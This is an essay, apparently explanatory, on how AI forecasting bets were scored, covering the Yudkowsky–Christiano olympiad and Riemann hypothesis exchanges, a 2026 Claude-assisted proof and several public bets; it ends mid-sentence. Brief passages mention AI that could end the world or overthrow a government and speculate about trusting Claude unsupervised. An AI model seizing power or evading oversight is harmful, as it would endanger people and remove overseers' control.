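The olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that he "would not be surprised at all" if AI made headlines by proving theorems in 2023 and then won gold in 2024. He suspected that theorem-proving programs needed one key idea. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at around 1%.

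A reader mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave about 8% to a win by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his figure was at least 16%, and later said he had doubled a forecast that had struck him as absurd. He admitted that Christiano's 1% made him nervous and had probably shifted his considered opinion, but said they should compare the estimates they had reached before hearing each other's. Christiano then gave less than 4% for the end of 2025.

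Yudkowsky asked what in Christiano's model ruled out a win within four years, because he doubted anyone could predict that far ahead. He recalled asking a group of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing AI definitely couldn't do within two years. Only one answered, naming a language test that AI passed the year after the deadline. Christiano said he was relying on his sense of which results would be surprising, not on a trend line, since few people had worked on the problem. He was willing to test that sense.

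He then looked through the olympiads from 2011 to 2020 and found that he had underestimated how often four solved problems were enough for gold. He could imagine a machine winning gold in two of the ten years, and thought it would be tough but possible in another four and unlikely in the rest. A program could also try every year until it got an easy set of problems. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for the harder claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He suspected that other people's higher estimates had influenced him too, so the gap may have narrowed partly for reasons unrelated to his model.

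### Two conditions that could have changed the verdict

Christiano wanted a rule for choosing the "hardest problem" before anyone had seen the contest. Problem 6 would usually count as the hardest, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things).

Readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* objected that the organisers choose problems that are hard for people, not for machines. One pointed out that a program with the right built-in method could prove the third problem of 2005 in a single line. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought that a specialised program might have scored 35 points in 2015 without being close to solving the sixth problem. Christiano worked out that the chance of the hardest slot going to a problem that could be solved mechanically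 might by itself exceed his 4% forecast. He kept the forecast and said it would be fair to mark him down if an AI solved a problem like that.

The rule mattered in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of gold. They solved problem 6, which only five students had managed, so a judge who had only the words "hardest problem" might have ruled against Christiano. His rule picked problem 3 instead, because problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, and the systems had failed to solve problem 3. They had also spent up to three days on some problems, far longer than the students get.

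The other troublesome condition required developers to release their AI publicly before the first day of the olympiad. The two men had borrowed it from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems. Yudkowsky called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and limited his forecast to whether the ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano didn't care about the release either. If they had kept the condition, Yudkowsky would have lost, because the companies whose models won gold in 2025 did not release them before the contest.

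### The gold medals of July 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. Their models read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the students' time limits, solved the first five and failed on the sixth. Former medallists graded OpenAI's answers, and the olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's. One reader of Christiano's post thought at first that OpenAI's announcement didn't quite meet the terms of the bet yet. The prediction market on the question rose to 93% and later resolved as "yes". Christiano confirmed the result.

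The sixth problem in 2025 was about covering a grid with tiles, which is combinatorics, so the rule and the ordinary meaning of "hardest" agreed. Christiano had been right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but he gets no credit against Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for it. They also missed a useful side bet. Christiano thought an AI that won gold would have only a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, the fact that only five were solved would have favoured Christiano by 80 to 50, or about 0.7 bits, which is most of the one bit he lost on the medal.

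Christiano had written down in advance what he would conclude from various results. He gave bronze or silver about 20% and said that neither would change his mind, so the silver-level result of 2024 gave him no reason to update. A gold medal would make him think an abrupt takeoff more likely, but he would update somewhat less if AI won in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. His probability of an abrupt takeoff should therefore have ended up between his original 30% and the 50% he had planned for a full win. He had also said that a gold medal would suggest that his error bars were too narrow, and that takeoff would depend more on society and engineering effort than on steadily making models bigger.

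Besides the nature of intelligence and the pace of progress in crowded fields, Christiano said the result would barely affect two other parts of the dispute. One was the value of extending trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. The other was whether people will invest heavily in economically important uses of AI before the most powerful systems arrive, because proving theorems earns little money. These four parts cover most of what the two men had been arguing about. The medal is also weak evidence that Yudkowsky had an unusual insight. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view while he stayed close to 50%. If the commenter was right, the result mainly shows that Christiano was too sceptical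 about a field he had never worked in.

By 2025, one reader had "lost track" of which models had produced the disagreement. The post gave exact probabilities and Christiano's planned updates, but very little explanation of why Yudkowsky expected a medal.

### The Riemann exchange

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

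Yudkowsky brought it up in September 2021 because he thought it fitted his picture of the future better than Christiano's. In the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, he reasoned that a proof would make little money, so it had no particular place in Christiano's story, in which AI's growing earnings attract growing investment. In Yudkowsky's story, a proof was as natural a step towards powerful AI as economic growth was. He could imagine a stunning machine proof persuading Jeff Bezos to spend $50 billion on the next model, which would then end the world. He thought he had a good chance of seeing a proof while there was still "a year or two left".

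Christiano thought there was a one-third chance of an automated proof before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure might be above 90%. But Yudkowsky was confident only that growth wouldn't reach 7% before the end of the world. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at "maybe 65%" if powerful AI was relatively far off and 40% if it was coming within about five years. He thought that the faster things happened, the less likely anyone was to get around to this particular problem.

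He also worried that growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI, and wanted somebody to estimate the chance of that before he made a bet. This worry was reasonable, because world output grew by about 6% in 2021 as countries recovered from the pandemic, and the two men hadn't said how many years counted as "sustained".

Yudkowsky asked whether one third was Christiano's real estimate or only an upper limit, and whether Christiano would accept the weaker statement that an early proof sounded more like Yudkowsky's world. Christiano replied the next day that a proof was "not that surprising". He placed formal mathematics somewhere in the middle of the sequence of useful things AI might learn to do, and 7% growth fairly close to the end, so there was plenty of time for a proof to come first. They moved on to other questions without agreeing on terms.

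### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a more general version of it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof a day later. They had checked four things:

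- Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
- The code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, which guards against flaws in Lean's own logic.

Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own check of all 175,187 files found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Mathematicians are still working on an account that people can follow. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen intermediate statements that it doesn't prove, though the Lean version proves the theorem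 in full.

World output is still growing at roughly its usual 3% or so a year, so the proof has come before sustained 7% growth.

### How much credit the proof earns

If Yudkowsky's figure was 65%, the proof favours his forecast over Christiano's by 65 to 33, or about one bit of evidence. If his figure was 40%, the proof provides only about 0.3 bits. The proof came five years and two months after the exchange, so the world had lasted slightly longer than in the scenario for which Yudkowsky gave 40%. 65% therefore looks like the better choice, but nobody chose it before the result was known. If Yudkowsky had thought the two scenarios equally likely, his overall figure would have been 52.5%, and the proof would provide about 0.7 bits.

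Their figures also refer to different events. Yudkowsky's cover any proof before the end of the world, even one that came after growth had reached 7%, while Christiano's covers only a proof that came before such growth. Yudkowsky's probability for Christiano's event could therefore have been lower than his 65% or 40%, but not higher. If he had expected growth to come first in a fifth of the cases that made up his 40%, his probability would have been 32%, slightly less than Christiano's. He thought such growth was unlikely, so the true reduction was probably smaller.

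Christiano's figure was also uncertain. He gave one third as a quick answer, with a question mark, and sounded less doubtful the next day. The table shows what would have happened if he had settled on one half instead.

| Yudkowsky's figure | Christiano at one third | Christiano at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.96 bits for Yudkowsky | 0.38 bits for Yudkowsky |
| 40% | 0.26 bits for Yudkowsky | 0.32 bits for Christiano |

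Even with the figures most favorable to Yudkowsky, it would be wrong to add this bit to the one from the olympiad and conclude that his forecasts beat Christiano's by 4 to 1, because both outcomes depend on how soon AI becomes good at mathematics. If someone had asked Christiano about the Riemann hypothesis again after the gold medals, he would probably have given it a probability above one third, and the proof would have been weaker evidence for Yudkowsky.

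### Whether the proof was automated

Christiano had asked about an "automated proof", while Yudkowsky talked about the hypothesis being "machine-proven". The wording matters because a human mathematician was involved.

Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have solved it alone. He points out that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work over several months and didn't just type in a request to solve the problem. Anthropic provides some support for this by describing another attempt, in which someone did just ask Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but found a different new result along the way. That attempt doesn't show what a stronger model could do with the same request.

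In the account that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits both himself and Claude with a large part in the proof. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, Claude proposed repeating one operation a number of times that grows with the square root of the problem's size, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

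On a strict reading, a proof that depended on Alpöge's ideas wasn't automated. But Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to know whether AI would become this good at mathematics before it transformed the economy, and Alpöge's description of Claude's part suggests that it has, so for their purpose the answer should be yes. A judge who insisted on the strict reading would also have trouble keeping the question open, since any later AI could learn from the published proof. The two men could have avoided this by agreeing, for instance, that a proof would count if the people involved said an AI had supplied most of the new ideas.

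### What forecasters expected a week earlier

Almost nobody expected a proof in 2026. Olle Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Mowshowitz adds that the Metaculus estimate was in the 2040s as recently as July, but many forecasters there don't update their estimates, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. According to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

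The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more cautious in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. The proof already existed by then. According to Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude finished it on 16 November, and some people were still forecasting 2035 after that date.

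Within a week, traders on a prediction market raised the probability that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

The early date surprised people, but it doesn't improve either Yudkowsky's or Christiano's score. In 2021 they discussed whether a proof would come before fast growth or before the end of the world, and neither named a year. A proof in 2035, with the economy still growing at 3%, would have affected their scores in the same way.

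### What people have concluded from it

Yudkowsky reacted with alarm in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, calling the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". With earlier results, he said, one could suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had chosen this one beforehand. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be tested, including making AI better at building AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet enough for weapons but shows that the process works.

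That answers the suspicion about picking easy problems, but not a doubt Yudkowsky raised in 2021, when he warned that the Riemann hypothesis might turn out to be "unfairly targetable" by methods still far from general intelligence. A problem can suit machines unusually well even if people chose it decades ago. Williams takes this possibility seriously and suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

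Häggström, a mathematician, sides with Yudkowsky because he thinks mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. Some people had replied that the problem must have been easier than expected. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's, who accepted the point but said that much more efficient ways of building AI might then also be easier to find than expected.

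Josh Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that powerful AI is probably close but doesn't think the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes a catastrophe more likely. He thinks it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world on its own. He also sees the proof as a sign that people can trust Claude to work unsupervised for weeks, and hopes that a similar AI could do the research needed to make later ones safe. Part of his evidence is the absence of news about Claude doing anything like breaking into a university's computers, which is weak support for a general claim about its behaviour. A commenter replied that the proof is good news only if AI safety is a solvable problem of roughly this difficulty, and that if no lasting solution exists, an AI that can prove the hypothesis will mostly help people build more powerful AI.

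Christiano was already very worried before the proof. In *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), an interview published four days earlier, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In 2022 he had expected an olympiad gold to raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 to only 40%, so most of the change must have come from other evidence.

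## Comparing forecasts of AI progress by what each side says will not happen

Yudkowsky and Christiano needed days of conversation to find a few outcomes on which they differed. A group can search faster if everyone gives a probability for each outcome on one fixed list. The organiser keeps the outcomes on which the answers differ most, then scores everyone's forecasts when the dates set for those outcomes arrive. Nobody has to guess what anyone else believes, and the same person can doubt one outcome that others expect and expect another that others doubt.

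### Ranking a list by disagreement

Suppose ten colleagues answer Mira's list. Five give a 90% chance that the legal department will approve the release within three weeks, and five give 10%. When asked whether the company will have a new office by June, one says 90% and nine say 10%. The highest and lowest answers are 80 points apart on both questions, but the group is evenly split on the approval, while only one colleague disagrees with the rest about the office. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 40 points for the approval and 24 for the office.

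The organiser can also rank the questions in bits, using the uncertainty H in a forecast of p:

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

expected bits = H(average forecast) − average of everyone's H

A question's value here is how much an organiser who starts by trusting all ten people equally should expect to learn from the result about whom to trust. It equals the uncertainty of the average forecast minus the average uncertainty of the individual forecasts. A forecast of 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a forecast of 10% or 90% has 0.47. The average forecast for the approval is 50%, so that question is worth 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. The average for the office is 18%, so that question is worth 0.21 bits. If all ten colleagues had said 50% about the approval, the average would have been the same but the question would have been worth nothing, so a published average can hide the disagreement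 that someone is looking for.

To score the list, the organiser adds up, for each person, log2 of the probability they gave to what happened on each item. If the approval comes in time, people who said 90% get −0.15 and people who said 10% get −3.32. The difference is 3.17 bits, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. The organiser should compare two people only on outcomes that both answered, or someone could do well by skipping the hard ones.

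### Carlini's questionnaire

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) complained that people with confident opinions about AI state them too vaguely for anyone to refute. For example, they say that AI can never reason, but not that it will never beat a human at Go. In November 2024 he put 30 questions online about 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. Half ask for the probability of an event, and the other half ask for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the true number, such as the share of entrants that the best AI system will beat in a programming contest. People could skip questions, and Carlini offered to email them a reminder of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

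The respondents were readers of Carlini's website who chose to take part, and he doesn't say how many there were. When he published the answers the following February (Carlini, 2025), it was too early to score them, but he could already see that many of the ranges were too narrow. On the programming contest, no single number fell inside more than half of the ranges, so whatever happens in 2027, at least half of the respondents will have been wrong about a range they were 90% sure of.

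Some people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI lab would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Somebody else gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion, which is very likely to be right but is too wide to be useful. A standard scoring rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and the lowest total is best. Under this rule, the narrow range scores better than the wide one unless the true value is above about $1.5 trillion.

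Experts in an older survey did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes how they predicted when AI would reach a list of milestones. Their central dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% ranges, because AI still hadn't done it. But these were the experts' combined forecasts, and combining forecasts from people who disagree tends to widen the range.

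The yes-or-no questions are more useful for finding contrastive predictions. On one of Carlini's questions, most people were very confident either that the outcome would happen or that it wouldn't. Some commented that extending AI to new domains is hard, and others that AI could probably do the task already.

Changing a forecast's date could create or remove a disagreement. Respondents were split on whether most people would trust AI to give them the best answer by 2027, but almost all expected this by 2030. They were nearly certain that the transformer would still be the dominant design in 2027 and highly confident that it would not be in 2030, but they might disagree about 2028 or 2029.

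Comparing one person's answers also shows whether they are consistent. Carlini was surprised by how many people thought AI labs would be worth tens of trillions of dollars but doubted that AI would start improving itself. He would have expected such a valuation to require self-improvement.

### Public bets and doubts since 2022

Public disagreements about AI usually involve two sides and a single verdict. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* challenged people who thought AI might be only a few years from becoming extremely dangerous. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet that the blogger Scott Alexander made that June with a commenter called Vitor, who doubted that AI would soon draw complicated scenes correctly. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a critic of AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left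 OpenAI, published a bet with each other in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explained why he doubted a forecast by Anthropic in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The mathematician Daniel Litt bet against Besiroglu in 2025 on terms that appear in Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, disagree about the industry's revenue. (This is a different Marcus.)

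| Outcome | Doubter | Expecter | Odds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of seven milestones by the start of 2026, or by the start of 2030 | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | Tomás B. for 2026, Nathan Helm-Burger for 2030 | For 2026, $500 each; for 2030, the doubters' $500 against $1,500 | Both doubters conceded in 2023 |
| An image model draws three of five scenes correctly on 1 June 2025, with ten attempts at each | Vitor | Scott Alexander | $100 each | Alexander won |
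| AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Gary Marcus | Miles Brundage | Marcus's $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, for charity | Open |
| "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | Ryan Greenblatt, at 6% | Anthropic, perhaps at 50% | No bet | Open until July 2027 |
| AI produces number theory papers good enough for a top journal by 2030, for at most $100,000 each | Daniel Litt | Tamay Besiroglu | 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour | Litt has conceded |
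| AI can do virtually everything the best humans can by about 2035 | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | The *AI 2027* group | No bet | Open |
| Two of three AI revenue figures collapse by the end of 2026 | Marcus | Remmelt | Marcus's $25,000 against Remmelt's $5,000 | Almost over, with no collapse |

### A list the doubters hadn't checked

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if any two of these happened:

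- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- AI solves over 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a set called APPS, on the first attempt
- AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad
- a lab trains one model with more than 10^30 operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices
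- a robot washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed without breaking any
- Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the earlier deadline. When Barnett reviewed the list, he was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been on almost every item. Extending existing trends would have taken AI past the MMLU score and the training threshold in time. He downloaded MATH only after offering the bet, and then estimated that about 80% of its problems needed only routine calculation. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. Incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests. His Tesla threshold was below ordinary human driving, since most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. He still thought he had been fundamentally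 right only about the dishwashing robot.

The odds also matched the dispute badly. The post that Barnett and Besiroglu were answering had given a chance of over 30% that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Someone who believed this might still refuse the bet, because only people who gave the milestones at least a 50% chance by 2026 or 75% by 2030 could expect to make money on average. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of dangerous AI, so such a person should find them much more likely than 30%. But he thought the milestones would probably be met by 2030, which meant he would lose that bet. He took it because he would gain three times what he risked, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning.

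### Five pictures and ten attempts

Alexander and Vitor wrote down five scenes in 2022. One was a raven with a key in its mouth perching on a woman's shoulder in a library, in the style of stained glass. Alexander would win if one picture out of ten was right in every detail for at least three of the scenes. The writer Gwern would judge any dispute.

At the time, the best model managed none of the scenes. Three months later, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had managed three, but data labellers at the company Surge accepted only one. In January 2024 they accepted two from DALL-E 3. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

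Allowing ten attempts at each scene makes a large difference. A model that gets each scene right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one correct picture in ten attempts, and therefore a 77% chance of getting at least three of the five scenes right. With a single attempt at each scene, it would win less than 1% of the time. In a comment on Marcus's blog, Vitor said he had realised shortly after making the bet that the ten-attempt rule was too generous, but wouldn't withdraw because of it. 4o didn't need the extra attempts.

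Both men had made bolder claims before they agreed on terms. Alexander had expected such problems to disappear with a few months of research, and Vitor had thought that truly solving them would take something close to general intelligence. Alexander's first guess was far too early, but the bet gave him three years. Other people also guessed too early. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy the head of Surge by the end of 2023, but no model did.

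### The ten tasks

Six of the tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet call for the abilities of ordinary adults or experts. An AI must follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate obituaries, learn almost any video game within hours, write legal briefs without inventing cases, and write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays that could win an Oscar, making discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

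Brundage needs AI to do eight tasks, so it must do at least two of those four. Even if it can convert the proofs, it must also produce at least one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. He is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, which makes sense only if he gives himself at least a 91% chance. If the tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 89%, including the Pulitzer-quality books. In January 2025 the forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%. They were also almost certain that AI could answer questions about a novel before 2030, so they evidently didn't doubt every task equally. If Marcus and Brundage had each given a probability for every task, readers could see where they disagreed.

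Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote in September that the number of tasks AI had solved was still "approximately zero". That is one side's count, and it now looks too low. The Lean version of the Riemann proof suggests that AI is close on the tenth task, although an amendment to the bet requires it to convert proofs from 20 published papers without a failure. The judges, whom both men must accept, can take months after the deadline to decide. They can also count a task that AI could do at modest cost even if no company has tried it.

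### What Anthropic would have to expect

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Greenblatt defined this in testable terms as AI that can automate nearly all AI research, most remote scientific research, and the vast majority of remote office work. He would call the forecast false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

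Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance and guessed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If both figures are right, the evidence would favour Anthropic by 8 to 1 if powerful AI arrived on time, and Greenblatt by a little under 2 to 1 if it did not. Greenblatt warned against concluding too much from the failure of one forecast given a 50% chance.

He didn't want to wait until 2027 for an answer. He wished that Anthropic had named earlier outcomes that it expected and he doubted, and that would change his mind if they happened. Since it hadn't, he worked backwards from March 2027 and wrote some himself:

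- by March 2026, AI makes the company's research engineers 1.8 times as fast
- by June, nearly 3 times
- by September, about 5 times, with AI completing most engineering tasks that would take a person many months
- by December, AI can do virtually all research engineering.

Anthropic never endorsed this timeline, so a missed milestone counts against Greenblatt's reconstruction more clearly than against the company. Outsiders also can't easily measure how much faster a company's engineers have become.

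Greenblatt made the timeline by shortening the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its original length, which would require progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, puts actual progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts it at 70 to 90%. On that evidence, Greenblatt's doubt still looked right in mid-2026. But he based part of his case on a long-running trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete, and by early March Cotra already thought her own forecast of that length for 2026 had been too low.

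Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with the *AI 2027* group is much harder to score. In Taylor's collection, *AI 2027* gives 2028 as a rough median for an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineer, only faster and more cheaply, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that transformative effects will take decades. Both could be right, because the first forecast is about AI's capabilities and the second is about its effects on society. The table lists the outcome on which the two sides differ most clearly, and it may take until 2035 to settle.

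### Doubts that held and successes that missed

The side that expected the outcome won all three settled bets in the table, but this makes its forecasts look better than they are. An outcome can happen years before its deadline, while the side that doubts it usually can't win until the deadline passes, so the expecting side will have most of the wins halfway through.

Forecasts with short deadlines give the opposite impression. Taylor graded these as false or mostly false at the end of 2025:

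- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025
- Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year
- Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months
- an anonymous forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which the best score was 37.2%.

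Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor graded him correct. But Taylor had wrongly doubted that AI would solve a word puzzle. Taylor also warns that striking forecasts about the next year tend to come from people who expect a lot from AI, so a list of such forecasts will contain more wrong predictions that AI would succeed than wrong predictions that it would fail.

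A forecast can also miss its deadline and still be right about what AI can do. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven months after McLau's deadline. McLau was wrong about 2025, but less wrong than someone who had said the feat was impossible.

Cotra avoided some of these problems by choosing easier and harder outcomes in the same subjects. In January 2026 she named ten things AI might do by the end of the year, and gave five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. Her scores appear in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

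| Subject | About 80% | By mid-August | About 20% | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
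| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Cotra thought that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster overall than she had predicted, and that mathematics was furthest ahead. Litt conceded a similar point in the same month. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt's bet grew out of a March 2025 social media thread mocking overblown claims about AI. Besiroglu had doubted AI progress in the earlier bet, which he conceded in 2023, but he expected it in his bet with Litt and won.

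### How the choice of outcomes distorts the comparison

Doubters tend to choose predictions that feel safe. *zeshen's Shortform* lists economic predictions like this, including that the top 1% will receive less than 35% of all income. In the United States they now receive roughly 20%, so AI could raise their share to 30%, an enormous change, and the doubter would still win. The bet on an AI crash has the same weakness. Remmelt wins if two of three things happen: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. AI shares could lose half their value without any of these happening.

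The side that expects an outcome has the opposite temptation, to choose one that has nearly happened already. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Greenblatt, arguing against Anthropic's forecast, extended the existing trend and got 16 hours by the end of 2026. Both expected agents to reach eight hours, so that outcome doesn't distinguish their views.

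Even careful, fair-minded people will favour outcomes that are easy to specify. Cotra noticed that this gives AI an advantage, because AI also does best on tasks with clear instructions and a clear test of success. For example, a mathematical proof is easier to specify and check than the work of a wedding planner, who has to deal with vendors who change their minds. Cotra therefore didn't automatically raise her estimates for more extreme developments when AI beat her milestones.

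An AI may also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to show. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won his bet but denied that AI had mastered *compositionality*, which means building a whole correctly out of its parts. The bet's five scenes had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked the same model for a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other characters on a stage, and it failed four times in a row. But it got one new scene right, in which a scientist at a nightclub balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee. These results suggest that the model had learned more than the five scenes but had not fully learned the general skill.

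When an outcome that someone doubted happens, how much they should change their mind depends on what they thought it tested. In the two years before he conceded, Barnett moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. A reader thought he should accept that dangerous AI would come by 2029, but Barnett still expected a long gap between high scores and large effects. That was reasonable, and it means his seven milestones were a poor test of the view he wanted to challenge.

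Finally, a list includes only what its writers thought of. Carlini capped the answers to one of his questions at $3 trillion and regretted it when many people's answers for 2030 reached the cap. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that the AI Digest survey it analyses helps to track a worldview like that of *AI 2027*. People who expect AI to spread slowly would probably have asked more about how hospitals and small companies use it. One remedy is for each side to write half the list and for everyone to answer all of it. A doubter can still fill their own half with safe choices, but also has to give probabilities for the other side's half.

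### Two complaints about moved goalposts

In his victory post, Alexander complains that doubters keep changing the test. He says people have repeatedly named something AI could never do without "real understanding", and AI has then done it by getting better at matching patterns.

Marcus can fairly say that he never accepted the five scenes as a test. In June 2022 he had told Alexander that the important question was whether the general kind of failure persisted, not whether AI could handle particular prompts. In the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, he asked which specific claim of his had supposedly turned out wrong. But the claim that a general kind of failure persists is easy to defend indefinitely, since someone can always write a harder prompt. Alexander found one himself, involving a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, and he expects future models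 to solve it. Marcus has now predicted that easy counterexamples will still exist at the end of 2027.

They could settle this with a rule like the following, which they would have to agree on before seeing the results:

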